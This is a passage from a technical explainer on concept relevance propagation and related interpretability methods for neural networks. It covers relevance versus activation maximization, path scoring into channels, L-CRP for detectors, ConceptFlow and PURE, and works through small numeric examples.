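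A condition set also lists units rather than connections. Suppose we want the path from a3 through c and the path from a1 through d, which carry −1 and 1. Listing c and d in one layer and a1 and a3 in the next would also let relevance through the connections from a1 to c and from a3 to d, making the total 5 instead of 0. To include only the two paths we want, we need two passes, one for each path.

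People can choose the conditions themselves or by ranking. Achtibat and colleagues prefer to rank the units of a layer by their relevance to the current prediction and condition on the highest-ranked ones. They choose the layers arbitrarily, to illustrate higher, middle and lower parts of a network, so they could miss a concept that the network represents mainly in another layer.

### Total and regional relevance

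The total relevance of a concept is the sum of the conditional relevances in any one layer below the mask. For c, this sum is 4 at both the lower units and the inputs, so fur accounts for two thirds of the dog score. An ordinary LRP pass already gives this number as the relevance of c. The conditional pass also shows which parts of the input the 4 points come from. With biases or the epsilon rule, the total at the input differs somewhat from the total at the channel.

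A heatmap can give the wrong impression of which concept has more total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues found that, in a photograph of a dog, the fur channel contributed more to "dog" than a channel for eyes. The ordinary heatmap suggests the opposite because the relevance for the eye is concentrated in a few bright pixels, while the relevance for fur is spread thinly over the body.

We can also sum over a region instead of the whole input. If we treat x1 and x2 as two regions of an image, fur contributes 2 in each, while d contributes 1.75 in x1, nearly as much as fur, but only 0.25 in x2.

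Achtibat and colleagues use such regional sums to draw a "concept atlas". They divide an image into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, and colour each patch by its most relevant channel. For a photograph that a bird classifier labelled as a northern flicker, channels they named "red spot" and "black eyes" dominated the head, and two channels for dots covered much of the upper body. The "red spot" channel was also the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names reflect their own subjective reading of example images.

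The calculation also works in reverse, so one can choose a region and rank the channels that contribute there. This ranking identified the watermark filters on the photograph of the safe.

### Starting at the output or at the concept

Achtibat and colleagues describe seeding relevance either at the output or at the concept's own activation. An output seed shows what feeds the fur channel on its way to "dog", while an activation seed shows what makes the fur channel respond, regardless of class. For the activation seed, they set the relevance of every position in the channel to its activation and the relevance of all other channels to zero, then propagate down from there.

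For a single unit, the activation seed and the output seed split relevance among the units below it in the same proportions, just as the dog-minus-cat seed left the proportions below c unchanged. From d, the activation seed sends 2 to a1 and 2 to a3, while the output seed for "dog" sends 1 to each.

The output seed can also reverse the signs. If the weight from d to "dog" were −0.5, d would have a relevance of −2 and would pass −1 to each of a1 and a3. Both units activate d, but a reader could mistake them for units that suppress it. If the weight were zero, d would receive no relevance and would have none to pass to the units that activate it.

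A channel with many positions can have a different relevance at each one. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a fur rug. The fur channel has an activation of 4 at a position on the dog and 6 at a position on the rug, and two lower channels, u and v, supply all of this activation. The dog score weights the position on the dog by 1 and the position on the rug by 0.25, so their relevances are 4 and 1.5.

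| Lower channel | Contribution on the dog | Contribution on the rug | Relevance from the activation seed | Relevance from the output seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| v | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.25 |

The activation seed ranks v first and the output seed ranks u first. Both rankings are correct. Channel v does more to activate the fur channel in this image, but mostly on the rug, which matters less for "dog". If the rug counted against "dog" with a weight of −0.25, the output seed would give v a slightly negative relevance, even though v contributes the most to the fur channel's activation.

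To find what activates a concept, one should therefore start from its activation, or at least check that starting from the output ranks the lower channels similarly. Achtibat and colleagues do not always separate the two questions. Their composition graphs show the lower channels that feed a chosen channel. They compute these graphs starting from a particular prediction, but describe the lower channels as responsible for the chosen channel's activation.

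They also use the activation seed to work out what a channel responds to. An example image usually contains much more than the concept, so they first crop it to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given unit. LRP can find this area with a rule that ignores weights and activations and divides relevance equally among all connected lower units, so that every pixel with nonzero relevance belongs to the receptive field. Within the crop, they compute a heatmap from the activation seed, smooth it, and black out everything below 40 percent of the maximum.

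One set of examples includes a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drilling machine that gives off a blue spark. Achtibat and colleagues say the dot and the blue spark distracted them at first. The heatmaps instead highlighted the stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks to the right of the machine, so the channel seems to respond to thin, roughly parallel lines. Enlarging the channel's activation map to the size of the image is simpler, but the result is blurred, and fully connected layers have no such map.

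### Choosing example images by relevance

Example images give a channel its name, so the way people choose them matters. The usual method, Activation Maximization, here scores each image in a dataset by the channel's activation, either summed over all positions or taken at the strongest one, and shows the images with the highest scores. Relevance Maximization, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced together with concept relevance propagation, replaces the activation with the relevance for a chosen output:

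Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ) or maxᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

The index i runs over the positions of the channel. The output can be the true class, the predicted class or any other.

The two methods can choose different images because a strong activation may have no effect on higher layers. Consider a unit y = ReLU(u − v). In one image, u is 10 and v is 12, so y is 0 and neither u nor v receives any relevance through it. In another, u is 3 and v is 1, so y is 2. If y has a relevance of 2, u receives 3 and v receives −1. Activation Maximization would choose the first image to illustrate u, and Relevance Maximization would choose the second. Achtibat and colleagues explain the difference with a unit of the same kind.

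Activation and relevance also differ in trained networks. Within one channel of a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues compared each unit's average activation with its average relevance and found a correlation of only 0.111. For a single strongly active unit, the correlation across images was 0.547.

Channel 350 in one of the later layers of VGG-16 shows how much the choice between activation and relevance can affect a channel's name. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are kinds of vehicle, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance are alligator, limousine and crocodile. The channel seems to detect a coarse pattern that the network uses mostly for reptile skin, and bananas and artichokes resemble it closely enough to activate the channel strongly.

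In the top image by relevance, an alligator, this channel is the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. In the top image by activation, an ambulance, it ranks 27th, with 0.8 percent. On their own, these percentages only weakly support Relevance Maximization, because they measure relevance, which is also how the method selects images.

Comparing two filters in the first layer of a bird classifier provides better evidence, because the result can be checked independently against the weights, which apply directly to the image's red, green and blue values. Both filters activate most strongly for green, and Activation Maximization shows green images for both. Judged by relevance, however, one of them, channel 55, detects yellow. Channel 55 has large positive weights for green and suppresses blue, the opposite of yellow, so it also responds strongly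 to yellow. The other filter, channel 38, suppresses red and responds much less to yellow.

Relevance Maximization also depends less than selection by activation on whether we sum over positions or take the maximum. For one VGG-16 channel, summed relevance, maximum relevance and summed activation all chose maritime scenes, but maximum activation chose mostly dog legs with long fur. For another channel, summed activation favoured round shapes and orange colours, while the other three methods found bow ties and neckties. Across the convolutional layers that Achtibat and colleagues tested in VGG-16, the sum and the maximum agreed on more images when they used relevance than when they used activation. Greater agreement makes the method more robust but does not prove that it finds the right concept, and Achtibat and colleagues concede that a clear quantitative comparison is difficult.

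Since relevance depends on the output, one channel can have a different set of examples for each class. Filter 457 in a later layer of VGG-16 contributes most to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Sorting the examples by class shows that the filter responds to red features, such as berries and painted stripes. The label "fur" for channel 274 describes only how the network uses the channel for dogs, and other things might activate it just as strongly. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at examples chosen by relevance and by activation, although they warn that the images with the strongest activation may not be typical.

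### Segmentation and object detection

Ordinary heatmaps add little for object detectors and for segmentation models (which assign a class to every pixel), because the heatmaps tend to resemble the predicted box or outline. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues therefore adapted concept relevance propagation to these models as L-CRP, where the L stands for localization. L-CRP uses the same masking but a different seed, since these models have many outputs for one image.

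For segmentation, the seed for a class is its score at each pixel where that class has the highest score, and zero elsewhere. If three pixels have scores of 3, 2 and 1 for "bus", and 1, 1 and 4 for "road", the seed values for "bus" are 3, 2 and 0. A user can restrict the seed to a smaller region, such as the wheels of the bus. Because LRP is additive, the result is the same as explaining each pixel separately and summing the heatmaps.

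For a detector, L-CRP uses one box's score for one class as the seed. Two giraffes in the same picture can then have separate explanations, which contrasting classes cannot provide. However, L-CRP does not explain why a box has a particular size or position, which was one of the questions that contrastive relevance propagation addressed.

The giraffes also show how activation differs from relevance. In the YOLOv6 object detector, Dreyer and colleagues found a channel for the spotted pattern of giraffe skin. The channel activates on every giraffe in the picture, but the L-CRP heatmap for one detection concentrates on the giraffe inside that detection's bounding box.

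Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on two segmentation models, UNet and DeepLabV3+, and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. To compare propagation rules, they zeroed a layer's most relevant channels one by one and recorded how the output changed. They summarised the results for 100 predictions per model in a single score, which is higher when the output drops faster. For YOLOv5, the epsilon rule scored 2.43, the gamma rule 2.07 and the positive-only rule 1.89. Ranking the channels by activation scored 1.49, and it also came last on the other three models.

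The epsilon rule had the best score on every model except DeepLabV3+, where Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 3.79 against 3.25. The positive-only rule scored worst of the three LRP rules on all four models, which fits the evidence that it is less sensitive to the class. But the epsilon rule's relevances varied more among predictions of the same class than those of the other LRP rules, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as noise. They consider the gamma rule a good compromise. In YOLOv6, 18 percent of the channels held 80 percent of the relevance under the gamma rule, compared with 23 percent under the epsilon rule and 46 percent for activations.

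### Cost and software

One condition set takes about as much compute as one ordinary backward pass, because the mask only multiplies relevances by 0 or 1. A typical analysis uses one LRP pass to rank the channels, then one conditional pass for each heatmap. Heatmaps for the top five channels therefore take about six backward passes, however many channels the layer has. Achtibat and colleagues say a complete concept atlas takes on the order of seconds.

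Collecting example images takes longer, but it only has to be done once. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute behind the method, recommends doing this first for the whole model, then computing conditional heatmaps for individual predictions as needed. According to *zennit crp*, the PyPI page for the method's Python package, collecting examples for VGG-16 from the ImageNet test set takes 30 minutes on a Titan RTX graphics card.

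The software, zennit-crp, treats each channel as a concept by default but lets users define concepts differently. A condition set lists layer names with channel numbers, plus the number of the output. The program returns the heatmap, along with the activations and relevances of any layers the user wants to record, which is enough to rank channels. In version 0.6.0, the developers still listed a display for graphs of connected concepts as a planned feature and warned that the interface might change.

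The introductory example on PyPI uses a preset that applies the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and the positive-only rule to most convolutional layers. Someone looking for units that suppress a concept would need other rules, because the positive-only rule hides those units. Masking also doesn't prevent the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found, because that convergence doesn't depend on where relevance starts. Two channels in a high layer could have similar heatmaps for that reason alone. The limited reach of convolutional filters presumably slows the convergence, and the conditional heatmaps for the northern flicker fall on different parts of the bird.

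The package builds on Zennit, a more general LRP library that replaces the gradient calculations of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework. According to its *Getting started* page, Zennit works only for models made entirely of PyTorch modules, including the activation functions, so a model that calls ReLU as a plain function needs a small rewrite first. Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* documents a separate implementation in the Julia language and demonstrates it on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits.

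## Scoring and ranking the paths that lead into a concept

With condition sets that select one path at a time, we can score many paths from the same seed and sort them. The result is a ranking of the routes through which a network activates a concept. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the target concept and list the candidate paths that lead into it.
2. Run the network on an input and place a seed at the concept, equal to its activation.
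3. Score each path by multiplying the seed by the message fraction at every connection along the path.
4. Repeat this for other inputs and average each path's scores.
5. Sort the paths by their averages.

The list in step 1 matters as much as the arithmetic, because the ranking says nothing about paths left off it.

### Four paths into the fur channel

In the small network, c has an activation of 4, and four paths connect it to the inputs. Under the basic rule they score as follows:

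| Path | Fractions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x1–a1–c | 0.75 × 1 | 3 |
| x2–a1–c | 0.25 × 1 | 1 |
| x2–a2–c | 1 × 0.25 | 1 |
| x1–a3–c | 1 × (−0.25) | −1 |

The scores add up to 4. The heatmap for c gave both inputs a relevance of 2, but x2 contributes 1 through each of two paths, while x1 contributes 3 through a1 and -1 through a3. The heatmap doesn't show that cutting the connection from x1 to a3 would raise c to 5.

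With ReLUs and the basic rule, a path's score can be computed as the activation at the bottom of the path times the weights along it, because the activations in between cancel, as with gradient times input. For x1–a1–c this is 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. If any unit on the path is inactive, this no longer holds and the path scores zero, however large its weights are.

Whether to sort by signed or absolute value depends on the question. A signed ranking puts x1–a3–c last, which is right if we want to know what activates c. But if we keep only the top of a signed list of thousands of paths, we will miss the suppressors. An absolute ranking ties x1–a3–c with the two paths that score 1, so it suits finding which connections matter, as long as we keep the signs next to the scores.

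### Averaging over inputs

A single input shows only which paths were active for that input. With x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the activation of c falls to 2, and both paths from x1 score zero. We can reasonably combine this input with the original one by averaging the scores, or we can first divide each score by the activation of c and then average, so that every input counts equally.

| Path | Score, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | Score, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | Mean score | Mean share of c |
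|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1–a1–c | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| x2–a1–c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| x2–a2–c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| x1–a3–c | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

One path clearly has the highest mean score, but three paths tie for the highest mean share. The mean score gives more weight to inputs that activate the concept strongly, so it describes how strong activations arise. The mean share describes a typical activation, but it can become unstable when the concept is barely active, because it then involves dividing by a number close to zero.

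Averaging can hide a path whose score is positive for some inputs and negative for others. The shortcut implies that, under the basic rule and an activation seed, a path that starts at a ReLU unit has a sign fixed by its weights, so its scores cannot cancel across inputs. Paths that start at the input can change sign if input values can be negative, as pixel values often are after preprocessing. Paths between whole channels can also change sign, because a filter has a different weight for each relative position. For example, an edge channel might add 3 to the target when the edge lies above the object and subtract 3 when it lies below. If both cases were equally common, its mean score would be 0 and its mean absolute score would be 3. Reporting both means exposes the cancellation and takes almost no extra computation.

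### From units to channels

Few people want a ranking of single positions. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, each channel has 14 × 14 positions and each filter covers 3 × 3 of them, so up to 1,764 connections join one channel to another. Achtibat and colleagues add up the messages along all of them:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σ R₍ᵤ,ᵥ,ᵢ₎←₍ₚ,q,ⱼ₎

Here (p, q) is a position in the upper channel j, (u, v) is a position in the lower channel i, and the sum runs over all positions in both channels. In the photograph of the dog on the fur rug, this sum gives channel u its score of 4 from the activation seed, with 3 from the dog and 1 from the rug. A single pass from one channel scores every channel in the layer below. Sorting the scores in descending order lists the channels that most support the concept first, while ascending order starts with those that support it least or oppose it.

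Repeating this step layer by layer produces what Achtibat and colleagues call a concept composition graph. Their main example explains channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they named "animal on branch", using a photograph that the network classified as a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. The graph covers the two layers below and keeps the top two concepts at each step. Some of these describe the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and others describe plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". A percentage on each connection shows how much relevance flows along it.

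Achtibat and colleagues conclude that feathers, threads or fur, together with horizontal structures, activate the channel in this case, and that different paths can potentially activate it. This is more informative than the label because it suggests that the network builds "animal on branch" from a texture and a horizontal shape. The graph is also more specific than earlier ones such as SUMMIT, which summarise a whole class and cannot explain a single image. However, it describes only one photograph. Another animal on another branch might activate channel 102 through other channels, and only averaging over many images would show which paths are typical. Listing only the top two concepts also leaves out anything that suppresses the channel.

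Multiplying the percentages along a longer path in such a graph does not always give the path's correct score, because summing over positions discards where the relevance was. Suppose c sends a relevance of 2 to each of channels e and f. Both send all of it to channel g, but the relevance from e arrives on the left of the image and the relevance from f on the right. Channel g gets all its activation from channel h on the left and from channel k on the right.

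| Path | Exact score | Product of channel fractions |
|---|---|---|
| h–g–e–c | 2 | 1 |
| k–g–e–c | 0 | 1 |
| h–g–f–c | 0 | 1 |
| k–g–f–c | 2 | 1 |

The product is 4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 for every path, although two of the paths carry no relevance. Masking every layer on the path gives the exact scores. If the condition set lists c, e and g, only the relevance on the left of g remains, and all of it goes to h. Paths between single units don't have this problem, because a unit has only one position.

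Multiplying the fractions causes errors from the third step on. All the relevance in e came from c, so the message from e to g equals the exact score of the path from c through e to g. Channel g is the first to mix relevance from different routes. The graph for "animal on branch" stops two steps below its target, so multiplying would still give exact scores there if the fractions came from a pass restricted to channel 102, but a graph one layer deeper would require masks.

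### Too many paths to score

The later layers of VGG-16 have 512 channels each, so three such layers contain 512³, or about 134 million, paths into a single target. One masked pass scores all 512 channels in the lowest layer at once, but scoring every path would still take 512 × 512 = 262,144 passes per image.

Scoring a fixed list of paths takes the least computation. This works well for testing a hypothesis, such as that the fur channel depends on a particular texture channel, or for comparing the same paths across many images, but it cannot reveal paths that are not on the list.

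Greedy expansion produces a composition graph by expanding only the k most relevant channels at each step. With k = 2, it scores 8 of the 134 million complete paths after three layers. It can miss the most relevant path even in a tiny network. Suppose a concept with an activation of 10 passes 6 units of relevance to one channel and 4 to another. The first channel divides its 6 equally among six lower channels, and the second passes all 4 to a single one. Greedy expansion with k = 1 follows the first channel and ends with a path whose relevance is 1, missing the path whose relevance is 4.

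A larger k fixes this example but not every case. Under the basic rule, a unit can receive 5 from one neighbour and −4.9 from another, leaving an activation of 0.1. If it feeds the concept with a weight of 1, the two paths through it score 5 and −4.9, but its own relevance is only 0.1, so greedy expansion will probably drop it.

This cannot happen under the positive-only rule, because no fraction is negative or greater than 1. Extending a path can therefore never raise its score, which allows an exact search with a threshold. To find every path that carries at least 1 percent of the seed, we discard a partial path as soon as it falls below 1 percent. Since the partial paths in each layer add up to at most the seed, no more than 100 can remain at any stage. Three layers then need at most 201 masked passes, one from the target and up to 100 for each of the next two steps. However, the positive-only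 rule hides suppressors, and in a network that spreads relevance very thinly, no path may reach the threshold.

Work on graph neural networks has produced another exact method. These networks process data made of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and each layer updates every node using its neighbours. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) explain predictions with walks, which are paths that visit one node per layer. They score each walk with a product of LRP factors, but note that not every LRP rule has the necessary product structure. A network with L layers on a graph of M nodes has M to the power L + 1 possible walks (*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, 2022), so three layers and 20 nodes give 160,000.

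*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, which Xiong, Schnake and colleagues published in 2023, finds the best walk without scoring them all. LRP adds up the messages that reach a unit. Max-product search keeps only the largest one, in absolute value, and records where it came from. In the small network, starting from c:

- a1, a2 and a3 receive 4, 1 and 1.
- x1 can receive 3 through a1 or 1 through a3, so it keeps 3.
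- x2 can receive 1 through a1 or 1 through a2, so it keeps 1.

The highest value at the bottom is 3, and following the records back up gives x1–a1–c. The search uses absolute values because the best product contains the best partial product only if no factor is negative. To find the next-best walks, the algorithm divides the remaining walks into subsets and searches each one. The running time grows linearly with the number of layers, while the number of walks grows exponentially.

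This exact version works on single neurons. A node holds several neurons, just as a channel has many positions, so the relevance of a walk through nodes is the sum over the neuron paths inside it. According to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), the earlier search for walks through nodes is a heuristic because it replaces a matrix of LRP factors with averages. The paper presents a theorem that the best walk through nodes can be computed exactly in comparable time if the network has no skip connections (links that bypass one or more layers).

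If that is right, the same method should work for channels, though this is uncertain. Suppose one partial path brings a relevance of 3 to the left side of a channel, and another brings 2 to the right side. If the next channel down uses only the right side, the best path into it is the one with a relevance of 2. A search that keeps only the larger partial path for each channel would discard it. Any exact method has to avoid this error. Until someone checks the theorem on channels, masked passes with a threshold seem safer.

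### Contrasting two concepts

We can also find which routes favour one concept over another by giving the second concept a negative seed. In the small network, c and d both have an activation of 4, so we seed +4 at c and −4 at d.

| Route | Into c | Into d | c minus d |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1–a1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x2–a1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2–a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1–a3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The contrast moves the route through a2 above x2–a1, with which it used to tie, because a2 does not feed d. By absolute value, the route through a3 moves to the top, because a3 suppresses c and activates d. In a ranking for c alone, a3 looks minor, but it would be the obvious place to start if we wanted to turn one concept down and the other up.

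Choosing the size of the seeds takes more care here than with two output scores, because the activations of two hidden channels have no natural common scale. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all the weights into a channel by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10 without changing the network's outputs. The channel's activation becomes ten times larger, and so does its side of the contrast. Seeding +1 and −1 avoids this problem by comparing shares of each activation, but can give a different answer. With x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, a1 supplies 1 of the 2 units of c and all of the 0.5 units of d. It therefore contributes 0.5 units more to c than to d, although its share of d is larger than its share of c by 0.5.

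This combination of the two methods is derived from the additivity of LRP, and the numbers illustrate the arithmetic without showing that the contrast is useful in a trained network. Two published experiments come close to testing it. Gu and colleagues made contrastive heatmaps for hidden units but did not rank the routes into them. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did nearly the opposite. This shows that channels with similar activations can serve different purposes, but the experiment compared the channels' effects on a class, not what activates them. Two channels with similar activations would be a good first test for a contrast between concepts, because most of their shared evidence should cancel.

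### Relevance that behaves like probability

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) gives path scores a common notation. It starts from complete paths, with one neuron per layer, and assigns each path a relevance so that the relevances add up to 1. These relevances follow the rules of probability, except that they can be negative. The joint relevance of two neurons is the sum of the relevances of all paths that pass through both. Dividing it by the relevance of one neuron gives the conditional relevance of the other. For neurons in adjacent layers, this is the message fraction, such as 0.75 for x1 given a1.

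A complete path from an input n₀ to an output n_L then has the relevance

R(n₀, …, n_L) = R(n₀ | n₁) · R(n₁ | n₂) · … · R(n_L)

This is the structure of a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. Single neurons have this structure but whole channels generally do not, which also explains why multiplying the channels' fractions fails.

In this notation, ordinary LRP gives the joint relevance of an input and an output. Concept relevance propagation adds a hidden neuron, giving R(n₀, nₗ, n_L), and a channel path adds a set of neurons in each further layer. The target can also be something other than an output. Given c, the joint relevance of x1 and a1 is 0.75, and multiplying by the activation of 4 gives the familiar score of 3.

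Normalising also removes the losses to biases and epsilon, because Xiong and colleagues leave out the biases and rescale the remaining fractions to sum to 1. They argue that this makes relevance comparable across layers, and demonstrate it on a recurrent network that reads 100 steps, where only step 80 determines the label. Normalised relevance peaks at step 80, while unnormalised relevance explodes in the early steps. The unnormalised rule multiplies total relevance by 1.5 at every layer, so twenty layers inflate it about 3,300 times. The experiment is a good argument for conserving relevance, but not against the usual LRP rules, which already roughly do so.

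Paths of different lengths are not comparable, even when their units are. The path a1–c scores 4, and extending it to x1 reduces the score to 3 only because part of the relevance goes to x2. A ranking should therefore contain only paths that cover the same layers.

To test their scores, Xiong and colleagues use a form of ablation suited to paths. For two sets of units, A and B, in different layers, they calculate

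output − output without A − output without B + output without both

The last term corrects for effects that the two removals share. In the small network, with a1 as A and c as B, the "dog" score gives 6 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 4, which is the relevance that flows through both. The same calculation gives 1 for a2 and −1 for a3, which also match their path scores.

They then measured how well this quantity correlates with several ways of scoring sets of units. One test scored pairs of hidden units, and triples that also include a pixel, in a small network for handwritten digits. The other tests scored pairs of channels or pairs of clusters of similar positions in VGG-16.

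| Score | Digits, pairs | Digits, triples | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of separate relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Ablating the whole set | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance outperforms the other scores in every comparison, but those scores are weak baselines because they measure how much the units matter separately or as a group, and so had little chance of predicting an interaction. The correlations themselves are more informative. In a shallow network, path scores come very close to what ablation shows, with a correlation of 0.947. In VGG-16 the correlation is 0.528, so the scores account for only about 28 percent of the variation among channel pairs. They are useful for choosing which pairs to examine, but not accurate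 enough to trust the exact order. The VGG-16 scores also come from the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, so they cannot show that a lower channel suppresses a higher one.

In the same experiments, Xiong and colleagues looked for the pair of channels with the highest joint relevance in two of the last three convolutional layers, for each of three photographs. The best pairs focused on a bird's head or eye, the fins of whales and the body of a fish. They note that a greedy search, which chooses the best channel in one layer and then the best below it, often misses the best pair, but they do not say how often. With only two layers, an exhaustive search takes 512 masked passes, so there is little reason to use a greedy one.

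### Linking concepts by correlation

Relevance propagation traces contributions inside a network, whereas *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) links concepts by how they vary together across images. The method starts with a list of named concepts, arranged from simple to complex. For each filter, it creates an image of the pattern the filter has learned, blends that image with the original input, and uses an attention module to score how strongly each named concept is present. Repeating this over many images gives every concept a series of scores at every filter.

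For two filters in adjacent layers, they then calculate the Spearman rank correlation between each concept at the lower filter and each concept at the upper one. They link two concepts if the absolute value of their correlation exceeds a threshold. They also turn the correlations into a matrix whose rows each sum to 1, and multiply these matrices along a chain of filters, much as LRP multiplies fractions.

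The researchers tested this on two datasets that they labelled themselves, one of digits with 21 concepts and one of animals with 49. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" led to "cornered shape", which led to "digit 7". The result is easier to read than a list of channel numbers, and it describes a whole dataset at once. But someone has to supply the concepts, so the method cannot find one that is missing from the list.

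Correlation also cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs with it. If x1 and x2 always had the same value in the small network, a1, a2 and a3 would all correlate perfectly with c, but their relevances would still be in the proportions 4, 1 and −1. Taking the absolute value makes this worse by counting suppression as a link like any other. ConceptFlow's attention module also makes the concept scores sum to 1, so when one rises, others have to fall. This alone can produce negative correlations that look like links.

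Mu and colleagues checked the links by removing the corresponding weights. On the task of telling even digits from odd ones, removing close to 30 percent of the connections in this way reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. When they removed connections without such links, accuracy was still around 60 percent after nearly 95 percent of them were removed. This is fairly good evidence that the links mark important connections in that network, though it does not confirm the names attached to them.

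The result for animals is weaker. Accuracy fell to about 40 percent, but the two classes were split 60 to 40, so a network that always chose the smaller class would score the same. Mu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that they had damaged the network's semantic structure, because random guessing would do better. The other pruning methods ended at around 60 percent, the score for always choosing the larger class.

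## When a concept is not a single channel

Ranking the paths into channel 274 is the same as ranking the paths into "fur" only if channel 274 responds to nothing else and no other channel responds to fur. But some channels are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, as filter 361 does to watermarks, whiskers and spiders' webs. Several channels can also share one concept. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, ablated 20 filters to test the effect of a single watermark.

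*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible causes of polysemantic channels. The network may represent concepts as combinations of channels, or it may pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has channels, which is known as superposition. Superposition does little harm to the network if the concepts rarely occur together, as with a beak and a car mirror.

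### The effect on a ranking

Suppose a unit responds to fur in some images and to mazes in others, and three lower units p, q and r feed it:

| Path from | Score, fur images | Score, maze images | Mean, equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| q | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by the mean puts r first, although r is never the largest contributor on any image. No image uses both p and q, yet their equal means suggest that they work together. If nine tenths of the images showed fur, the means of p, q and r would be 3.6, 0.4 and 3, and q, the maze route, would rank far below the other two.

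A concept shared among channels has the opposite problem, because its relevance is split into shares that each look small. If four fur channels have a relevance of 2 each and one eye channel has 5, fur contributes 8 in total, but the eye channel ranks first. A greedy search that keeps only the top channel in each layer would miss fur altogether. Listing all four fur channels in the condition set fixes this, provided we know they belong together. Similar example images are not enough to establish that, as the four channels for buttons and keys showed.

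### PURE: sorting the images first

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate the concepts of a polysemantic unit by grouping the images that activate it. They assume that each concept reaches the unit through its own circuit, and that a unit becomes polysemantic when several circuits share it. The method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.
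2. For each image, attribute the unit's activation to every unit in the layer below.
3. Cluster the 100 attribution vectors with k-means, which groups them around a chosen number of centres.
4. Treat each centre as a separate "virtual" unit.

For a unit k with activation Aₖ, the attribution to a lower unit i is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

This is gradient times input again, so in a ReLU network each vector lists the basic rule's scores for paths one step long. In the example above, the vectors are (4, 0, 3) for fur and (0, 4, 3) for mazes. Clustering them recovers the two columns, and we can then rank the paths within each. PURE classifies a new image by computing its attribution vector and finding the nearest cluster centre.

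The tests used the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. One unit responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Such units seem to be a minority. In ResNet-50, splitting the images into two groups clearly helped for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units.

Dreyer and colleagues measured how well the groups separated by cropping each image to the part that mattered for the unit and comparing the crops using CLIP, a model that maps similar images to nearby vectors. In a good grouping, crops are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. PURE separated the images better than clustering by activations, an earlier method from O'Mahony and colleagues. This held in all three networks and for every number of clusters from two to five.

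PURE's results also came close to those from clustering the crops with DINOv2, another image model, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as an ideal visual separation. Using DINOv2 takes more compute because it needs the crops and a forward pass through a second network, whereas PURE needs only a partial backward pass.

### Why attributions separate concepts better

An activation vector describes everything the layer detects in an image, even things that don't affect the unit we want to explain. Unit 1028 in one of the ResNets responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of the images that activate it also contain boats or aeroplanes. Suppose one lower unit detects vegetation and another detects boats. Their activations might be (4, 0) in a picture without a boat and (4, 5) in a picture with one, so the distance between the activation vectors is 5. If the weights from these units to the horizon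 unit are 1 and 0, both attribution vectors are (4, 0), and the distance between them is zero.

Dreyer and colleagues checked this by correlating distances between pairs of images. Distances between attributions matched CLIP distances much better than distances between activations did. However, the activations came from the unit's own layer and the attributions from the layer below, so part of the improvement could come from the change of layer.

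CLIP is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement, as Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge. Unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs and windmills in different groups, even though the unit seems to respond to the same feature in both. To rank paths, we want to separate images that the network processes differently, whether or not they look different to us. A method could therefore do worse on the CLIP test because it groups the images correctly.

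With two clusters, PURE cannot properly separate a unit that responds to three concepts. It can also fail when images of one class are so similar that they form their own cluster, leaving all the other images in the second, as happened with lacewings in unit 614.

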